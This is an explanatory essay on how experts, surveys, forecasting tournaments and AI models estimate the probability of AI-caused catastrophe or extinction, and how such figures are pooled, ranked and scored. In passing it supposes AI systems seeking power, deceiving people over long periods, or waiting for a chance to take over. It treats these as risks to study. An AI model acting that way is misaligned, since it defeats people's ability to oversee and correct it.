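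| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Most humans die because AI takes over | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Quoted in 2026 | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Nate Soares | 2025 | Superintelligence kills everyone | None | Above 95% |

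Some of these people may have changed their minds between signing and giving their figure, and the figures don't all refer to the same event. But Aaronson, a computer scientist, and Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both meant everyone dying. Soares may have been assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. Even if he thought that had only a 50 percent chance of happening, his overall figure would be above 47 percent, more than 20 times Aaronson's.

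They also want different things. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution, partly because he thought the AI race was at least as likely to be central to saving humanity as to destroying it. Soares co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and objects even to the word "risk" because it makes the outcome sound too uncertain. A minister who knew only that both men had signed would not know how much they disagreed.

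Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs in the same group as pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously without panicking. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted he should have paid more attention to that word. If signing had required him to give a probability of extinction, he would probably have noticed the problem beforehand.

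The organisers had a good reason to leave out a number. As one reader pointed out in an online discussion at the time, every extra claim in a statement gives someone a reason not to sign it. Without a number, people who put the risk at 2 percent and people who put it above 95 percent could show together that worrying about extinction was respectable. The statement is good evidence that many experts were worried, but it gives very little information about how worried they were.

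In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a second statement, from October 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too. Their own estimates are fairly close, but people with very different estimates could support the same ban. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty for such a ban, think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the ban. They add that someone who isn't worried about misaligned AI might support a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment.

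### What AI researchers answered

Surveys can show how opinions vary among people who have signed neither statement. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that Kauk later asked language models. The 1,321 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

The gap between the median and the mean shows how lopsided the answers were. Half of the researchers said 5 percent or less, so for the whole group to average 16.2 percent, the other half must have averaged at least 27.4 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical researcher says 5 percent or that researchers say 16 percent on average, and most readers would not realise that both figures came from the same answers.

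A third figure that people often quote comes from another question in the survey. According to Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The 38 percent is a share of researchers, not the probability of extinction.

The survey can't show why the answers differ so much. The question specified no time frame, and no respondent had to defend their figure to someone who disagreed.

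### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with both problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast the same precisely defined events. Participants first worked alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Nobody could check forecasts about 2100, so the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

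A catastrophe was an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates at the end for AI:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly where the groups disagreed. The result is 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for AI experts, so they had similar views on how likely a catastrophe was to cause extinction. (This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.) They disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Nobody could have worked this out if the superforecasters had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and the experts that it was "a real possibility".

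*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the arguments changed few minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. In the discussion below the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were forgotten. This participant's teammates were mostly anonymous. Another doubted that people could settle such complicated questions in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

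One superforecaster thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. In his view, about half of the disagreement about AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century, because many of his colleagues saw its recent progress as another round of hype. The superforecasters' answers partly support him. In a final survey, their median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.225 percent. It rose more than fourfold, to 1 percent, on the assumption that AI would reach roughly human level, or transform the economy, by 2070. That was still a third of the probability the AI experts gave without that assumption.

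A person's general outlook also seems to affect their estimates. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases too, which suggests the dispute is not only about how AI works. The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, so their 3 percent estimate may not be typical of people who work on AI.

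Yet the two groups largely agreed about what to do next. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although one group's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was about eight times the other's. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving more to nuclear war than to AI.

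### Why the two sides stayed apart

In 2024 the institute published a smaller project designed to find the source of the disagreement. The project brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

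Even one of the best questions could be expected to close the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about 1 point, because both groups expected much the same things over the next few years. The participants also seem to have understood each other's arguments quite well. They disagreed mainly about what would happen later in the century, and about how far specific arguments about AI should outweigh the record of earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity.

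The institute then asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The worried group put the probability at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30. For the period before 2100, the worried group's estimate had been more than 160 times the sceptics'. The wider definition must account for some of the change, but the answers suggest that many sceptics thought AI could go very badly, but not so soon. Without numbers and deadlines, both groups would probably have kept thinking they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous.

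### Splitting an estimate into steps

People can also locate a disagreement by breaking an estimate into parts. In his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps towards a catastrophe by 2070. Each figure assumes all the previous steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically, at a price they can afford | 65% |
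| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith asked other researchers to review his work, and one thought the total should be much lower, mainly because they expected people to find it far easier to correct dangerous systems than Carlsmith assumed. Suppose someone agreed with Carlsmith on everything except the fifth step, and gave that 4 percent instead of 40. Their total would be about 0.5 percent, and both would know that they disagreed only about that step. The reviewer also named two things that could make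 correction fail: many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time, or one system suddenly becoming vastly more capable. Researchers can study how likely those are, which they could hardly do if they knew only that the two totals were 5 and 0.5 percent.

One weakness of the method, criticised by Soares among others, is that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, and small amounts of caution build up when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of six steps really has a 95 percent chance, the total is 74 percent, but someone who cautiously puts every step at 80 percent gets 26 percent. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent by 2022. His six steps are therefore better for finding where two people disagree than for showing that 5 percent is right.

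A commenter on Carlsmith's draft worried that readers remember only the lowest figure an author calls reasonable. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at between 1 and 10 percent. The commenter had gathered from private correspondence that over 80 percent of specialists thought the risk was above 10 percent, the top of that range.

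Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, instead gave separate estimates for different outcomes. He published them after people misinterpreted a few figures he had mentioned on a podcast. He gave a 22 percent chance that AI systems take over, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same period. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day and had about "0.5 significant figures".

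Even such rough figures cleared up a misunderstanding. One reader put the chance of a spoiled future at 80 to 90 percent and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20 percent than to 50. After seeing that it was 46 percent, the reader wrote that their views were closer than they had seemed.

Another reader gave a probability of over 95 percent that things would go badly if society failed to respond effectively to AI. Christiano replied that he would say about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover. The reader then explained that the 95 percent was for a case where people did make an effort and it proved inadequate, an assumption that already makes a bad outcome much more likely. Christiano still saw a real disagreement about how hard the problem is, but it was smaller than it had first appeared.

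### When numbers mislead

These exchanges went well because people asked each other what they meant. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people often don't ask, and that the term does more harm than good. He says "doom" can mean that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It can also mean that everyone dies soon after AI reaches human level, if it does, or soon after it becomes superintelligent. King says there are about ten other meanings. Some people include nuclear war and climate change, so a high p(doom) might come from someone who is mainly afraid of an engineered virus.

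Each meaning of p(doom) raises different questions. Someone who thinks today's language models can never reach human-level intelligence has a strong reason to expect no extinction in the next ten years, but that belief has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do if somebody built one. Two people can argue about p(doom) without noticing that one is discussing how fast AI will improve and the other how hard it is to control.

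A comment on King's post shows how different definitions of doom can make people think they disagree about what will happen and miss their real disagreement. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take power away from humans without killing them. Alice counts this as doom and says 90 percent. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5 percent and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks people will almost certainly stay in control. In fact, he expects them to lose control and thinks AI is worth that loss, which is what they should be arguing about.

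Numbers can create false agreement just as easily. Bengio gave 20 percent for AI turning out catastrophic, and Christiano gave 20 percent for most people dying soon after powerful AI arrives. But only 11 of Christiano's 20 points came from AI taking over, and the other 9 came from causes such as more destructive wars. If Bengio meant AI escaping human control, the closer comparison is Christiano's 22 percent for any AI takeover, but Bengio's wording leaves his meaning unclear.

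People sometimes attach a number to an event the speaker didn't have in mind. Aaronson once wrote that he might accept as much as a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this for his estimate of the risk from AI, and one asked him why it was so low. He realised that his answer depended heavily on the question. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was far higher than 2 percent, and he expected AI to be involved in some way because it would be involved in everything. But he put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent.

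Professional forecasters, too, can misreport what a probability refers to. At a conference in September 2025, a journalist asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He didn't mention extinction or a timeframe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) later cited this article for the claim that Amodei had estimated a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

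Amodei's "really, really badly" may cover much more than extinction, because his two figures add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a merely disappointing future. The institute could argue that he meant extinction, since he was answering a question about p(doom), which Axios had explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But in an earlier remark that Scher and colleagues quote, he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive.

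The mistake exaggerated the disagreement between Amodei and the institute's expert panel. The institute contrasted his 25 percent with the 2 percent that the panel gave to an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. If he had meant extinction by about that date, he would have been giving a worse event at least 12 times the panel's probability. But nobody knows what probability he would give to the panel's event, or to any event by 2050, so nobody can tell how far apart they are. Other journalists reported the remark correctly. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published the same month as the institute's article, included Amodei's words alongside his number.

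This mistake happened because Amodei attached an exact figure to an event he had described only loosely. King advises people to drop "p(doom)" and name the events they have in mind, as the institute does in its own forecasts. A journalist who wants a figure that others can repeat accurately could ask, "What is the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050?", and then ask separately about people losing control of their future.

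## Pooling judgments and ranking AI against other catastrophic risks

When several people give numerical probabilities for the same event, anyone can combine them into one figure or compare the event with other dangers. Anyone averaging "a remote chance", "a real risk" and "a toss-up" must first turn them into numbers, and a minister who hears that AI and nuclear war are both serious threats can't tell which is more likely.

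### Three estimates and one figure

Suppose three advisers put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1, 10 and 50 percent, and their minister wants a single figure. The mean is 20.3 percent and the median is 10. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The minister turns each probability into odds, which gives 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, then multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

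(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104.

Odds of 0.104 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or 9.4 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this way of pooling amounts to averaging the advisers' log-odds.

The mean is so much higher because it depends on distances in percentage points. The highest estimate is 40 points above the middle one, while the lowest is 9 points below it. In odds, the highest estimate is 9 times larger than the middle one and the lowest is 11 times smaller, so the two almost cancel out.

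| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 10% | 32.5% |

If one adviser moves from 1 percent to 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to about a ninth of its previous value. If one adviser says zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates. This sensitivity is a drawback when pooling estimates of AI catastrophe, because very low estimates are unstable. The college graduates' estimate fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when the question changed, which would have greatly lowered a geometric mean.

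*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule depends on how the advisers arrived at their numbers. If one of the three has the right picture of AI and the minister has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because each estimate has a one-in-three chance of being the one to use. The geometric mean suits sources that repeat the same evidence, since that evidence shouldn't count more than once.

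If the advisers have independent evidence and started from the same probability, the minister should combine the evidence itself. Suppose they all started at 1 percent. The first found nothing relevant and stayed at 1 percent, the second found evidence that multiplied the odds by 11 and reached 10 percent, and the third found evidence that multiplied the odds by 99 and reached 50 percent. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both 11 and 99 gives odds of 11 to 1, or a probability of about 92 percent. If they had all started at 50 percent, the same three final probabilities would combine to about 0.1 percent.

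People who estimate the risk from AI have mostly read the same arguments, so multiplying their odds would count those arguments many times. A minister who can't tell which adviser's view of AI is right can more easily defend using the mean of their estimates, although giving the advisers equal weight is itself a judgment about them.

### What tests of the rules show

The mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows. If no catastrophe happens, the three advisers score 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.087, while their mean forecast scores 0.041. If one happens, the advisers average 0.680 and the mean forecast scores 0.635. The minister therefore does better on average by using the mean than by picking an adviser at random, though the best adviser may still score better than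 the mean.

Tests on resolved questions don't clearly favour either kind of average. In the same work, averaging log-odds did not consistently beat the plain mean. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI systems' forecasts, reports Brier scores of 0.197 for the median and 0.194 for the geometric mean of odds, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which scores improved when researchers multiplied the average log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the pooled forecast further from 50 percent. This can help when each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. With a factor of 1.5, the advisers' pooled figure falls from 9.4 to 3.2 percent. But if the advisers had all started at 1 percent and found separate evidence that raised their estimates, the pooled figure should rise above 9.4 percent.

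The pooling rules often give similar answers to ordinary questions, so those questions are also a poor guide to which rule suits improbable disasters. In an example from *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), three weather models give a 10, 25 and 70 percent chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The mean is 35 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 31 percent. For the minister's advisers, by contrast, one rule's figure is more than twice the other's. Theory hasn't settled which rule to use either. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg examine two arguments for the geometric rule, raising several objections to one and amending the other.

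The minister has to choose a pooling method only if the pooled figures fall on different sides of a threshold for action. All three are high enough to justify a safety regulation that is worthwhile at any risk above 5 percent, but only the mean is high enough to justify a halt to AI development that is worthwhile above 15 percent.

### Why a larger panel may not help

Averaging removes errors only if people make different ones. If each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the error of the mean of n estimates has variance

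s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If people's errors are independent (r = 0), averaging a hundred estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single estimate's. The variance can't fall below half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, however many people are included, so averaging 241 estimates reduces it about as much as averaging two independent ones.

In Julian Kauk's November 2026 study of 241 language models from 33 developers, the median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The AI researchers' answers varied five times as much. Kauk cautions that the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' close agreement may therefore give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

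Copying may not fully explain the estimates, because more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher ones, from about 7 percent for a typical model at the cheap end to about 13 percent at the expensive end. Kauk raises the possibility that such models understand their own abilities better, but doesn't think the data show it. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than older models' estimates, possibly because newer models share more training data. The study is good evidence of what people will hear if they ask an AI system about the risk, but it adds little to the human estimates in the models' training data.

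Pooling forecasts from AI models can work well when researchers can check the results. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. In 11 groups, they found a pair of weaker models that could beat the strongest one. Adding more models did not consistently help, and other research they review found that the best models' forecasts can be highly correlated. Peng and colleagues also used earlier forecasts to learn how much weight to give each model, which isn't possible for human extinction because there are no past cases to learn from.

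A panel's average can also be skewed by who agrees to join. Imagine 1,000 researchers, half of whom put the risk at 1 percent and half at 20 percent, so the true average is 10.5 percent. If 10 percent of the unworried and 30 percent of the worried answer a survey, the replies average just over 15 percent. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error without correcting this bias. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament may have been unusually worried for this reason.

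Even a representative average can hide what people think. In the smaller project summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The mean of those two figures is about 10 percent and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7 percent, and neither resembles either group's view.

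A pooled figure is more useful with the range of individual answers beside it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts on many questions about AI and found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Toby Ord's table

Numbers also let people compare AI with unrelated dangers. The best-known comparison is a table in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which lists his estimates of the probability that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

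| Danger | Ord's estimate | Compared with asteroids and comets |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 | 100,000 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | About 33,000 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |

Adding the other dangers in the book brought Ord's total to 1 in 6. Ord said in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words. "A serious risk" could mean one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, which is enough to make people wear a seat belt, or it could mean something far higher. Ord assumed that readers would want to know which.

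Ord kept his personal estimates separate from the scientific ones. He meant his own figures to show the right order of magnitude and did not claim that his evidence would force readers to accept them. He explained the 10 percent for AI as a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future.

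The figures also assume that people will respond to the dangers. If humanity kept mostly ignoring them, Ord would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He expects near misses and better arguments to prompt enough action to halve that to about 1 in 6.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, welcomed Ord's table of risk estimates because it helps readers find where they disagree with him. But its author was surprised by the caption, which says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and thought that even the order of magnitude might be wrong for a subject like this. The author also couldn't tell whether the AI figure covered only an AI seizing control, or also deliberate misuse or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems.

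Before Ord published his table, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University ran an informal survey at a 2008 conference there on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including 5 percent from superintelligent AI and 2 percent from an engineered pandemic. The total is close to Ord's, but the agreement could easily come from shared ideas, because people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are not a random sample and Ord had worked among some of them.

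### Experts' and AI systems' estimates in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made a broader comparison in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, put similar questions to four leading AI models and launched a public dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). These are their probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

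| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts also estimated the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute used each expert's answers to calculate the share of this century's risk that came from AI. The median share was about two thirds if AI progress is rapid and about 30 percent if it is slow. AI's rank among catastrophic risks therefore depends heavily on how fast the technology improves, which a single overall figure would not show.

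The shares also depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought that other causes would remain substantial on their own. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, one person might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics, so two people who expect the same future could still rank the dangers differently.

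The panel gave much higher probabilities to a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, about 30 times the probability they gave to a global catastrophe by the same date. For the smaller disaster, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public gave 35 percent.

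Every week, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI models for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

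The models' estimate for 2050, 6 percent, is three times the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute considers such forecasts worth having because the best models now rival superforecasters on questions whose answers become known. But four models from two companies could easily make the same errors, and their research can turn up the experts' published estimates. Their answers are more useful for tracking changes over time. The group's estimate for 2030 rose by 42 percent when each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be near the high end of its forecast range.

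The models' forecasts, like the experts', attributed a large part of the risk to AI. The models' median probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5 percent. Dividing their median for an AI catastrophe by that figure puts AI's share at about 70 percent.

### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to compare their own risks with a safety limit. He and three of his students call the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant," after Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists considered whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and Compton later said he had approved the test after calculating that the odds were slightly less than one in three million.

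In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. He hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on the result, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

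Other dangerous industries already have numerical limits on risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), from Tegmark's group, cites American limits of 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. A company that calls its risk "very low", as Anthropic did, can't show whether it would meet such a limit.

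The units matter when comparing these risks, because an AI system that ran day and night with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per hour would have about an 8 percent chance of causing one within a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of an over 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade works out to roughly 1 percent a year. That is about a hundred times the reactor limit, and the limits concern much smaller disasters.

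Companies can't yet calculate the Compton constant the way engineers calculate the risk from a reactor. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and Compton could draw on the physics of nuclear fusion. A calculation for superintelligent AI would have to include guesses about how the system would behave and whether its makers would notice a problem in time. Companies also have a commercial interest in a low result, and a consensus estimate would keep any bias they share.

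Even a rough estimate could show that a company exceeds a strict risk limit. If regulators allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a company's best estimate was 1 in 100, the risk would still be ten times the limit even if the company had overstated it tenfold. A low estimate would be less conclusive, because one mistaken assumption could make it far too low.

### Measured frequencies beside guesses

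A table like Ord's lists a figure from astronomy beside a personal judgment about AI, and readers may trust both equally. That objection is fair, but the two estimates differ less in quality than they seem to, because Ord's asteroid estimate is also partly a guess. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hits Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next century they put it at less than a hundredth of that, because they have tracked nearly all of the large asteroids. But nobody has measured whether people would survive an impact by stockpiling food, so Ord had to judge that himself.

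Humanity's long survival also limits how high the risk from natural dangers could be. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 percent chance of ending it in each century, its chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. The real risk must therefore be much lower. This argument doesn't apply to AI, because people have only just begun to build it.

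Data on small disasters are a poor basis for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction. But that figure would describe today's technology, and people are worried about future AI.

Despite such uncertainty, a comparison can be reliable if the figures are far enough apart. If Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times too high, the true figure is 1 in 1,000, still a thousand times his figure for asteroids and comets. But if it is three times too high and his figure for engineered pandemics is three times too low, pandemics are the greater danger. The table therefore gives good reason to worry more about AI than about asteroids, but only a weak reason to rank it above engineered pandemics.

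Ranking can also exaggerate the danger at the top of the list. If ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a researcher is equally likely to overstate or understate each one tenfold, the researcher will almost certainly overstate at least one and report a top risk of 1 in 100. This is the optimizer's curse, in which random errors inflate the highest estimate and tend to push the dangers people know least about up the list.

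*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulated such a ranking and found that the top danger was typically overestimated by a factor of more than 50,000, though titotal calls this figure highly uncertain. With milder assumptions, the factor was still over 100. Dividing Ord's 10 percent by 50,000 would give 1 in 500,000, lower than most of his other estimates.

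The size of the correction depends on how large one assumes the errors to be relative to the real differences between dangers. AI may also top the list because people have specific reasons to fear it, such as the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than they are. Still, anyone who ranks dangers should reduce the least well-supported estimates the most, as Dario Amodei's formula does with rough claims about charities.

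Governments can't avoid ranking uncertain dangers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that governments must set priorities, and note that they don't worry much about alien invasions. Nobody has frequency data on alien invasions either, so ranking them low also takes judgment. Labeling each figure as a measurement, a model's result or a personal estimate would show readers where judgment was used.

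A government needs more than a ranking by probability to decide where to spend its money. Elga et al. (2025) studied how people divide $100 million among several disasters when the aim is to survive them all. The best division depends on how likely each disaster is and on how much the money would reduce that probability. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, pandemics have an independent 3 percent chance, and the whole budget could lower either the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points or the pandemic risk by 1 point. Spending it on AI would raise the chance of surviving both from 87.3 to 87.4 percent, while spending it on pandemics would raise it to 88.2 percent.

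## Scoring and updating estimates of an event that has not happened

Philip Tetlock responded to vague forecasting by collecting numerical forecasts and scoring them, but nobody could ever score a forecast of human extinction as correct, because nobody would be left to do it. If AI doesn't kill everyone, someone who put the risk at 10 percent can say they always thought survival was nine times as likely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests.

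### What a survived decade shows

Suppose Eva gives human extinction within ten years a 1 percent chance and Finn gives it 10 percent. Ten years later, everyone is still alive. Eva gave that outcome 99 percent and Finn gave it 90, so it favours her by only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

Someone who had thought Eva and Finn equally likely to be right should now favour Eva by about 52 to 48 and lower their own estimate of the risk per decade from 5.5 to 5.3 percent. If Eva and Finn repeated their forecasts every ten years, that person would need more than 300 years of survival to favour Eva by 20 to 1. The two forecasters' Brier scores for the first decade, 0.0001 and 0.01, would both look excellent, even though one estimate is ten times the other.

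Survival is a harder test for extreme pessimists. Someone who gave extinction within the decade a 95 percent chance gave survival only 5 percent, so surviving it would favour Eva over that person by about 20 to 1. But Nate Soares's estimate of above 95 percent has no deadline and may apply only if somebody builds superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody built it wouldn't count against him.

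### Indirect tests and their assumptions

Researchers could instead score Eva and Finn on questions that resolve soon, such as how well AI systems will do on a mathematics test next year, and trust whoever does better. This assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasting extinction. It might, because both depend partly on how fast AI improves. But extinction also depends on whether people could control an AI system far more capable than themselves, and no question about next year would test how well Eva and Finn judge that.

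Smaller disasters offer another test. Suppose Finn gives a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people by 2030, and Eva gives it 10 percent. If the event happens, the evidence favours Finn by 7 to 1, and it would take about 200 years of human survival to offset that in Eva's favour. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours Eva by 3 to 1.

This works only if small disasters and extinction have related causes. If a faulty AI system crashed an airliner, Finn would win the point, but the crash would be poor evidence that AI could escape human control. An AI system that was waiting for a chance to take over might cause no small disasters. A small disaster could also lower the risk of a large one, since near misses can prompt people to take precautions, as Toby Ord expects.

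Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say, so it needs no outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look for the most accurate answer, each person's best strategy is to look for it too.

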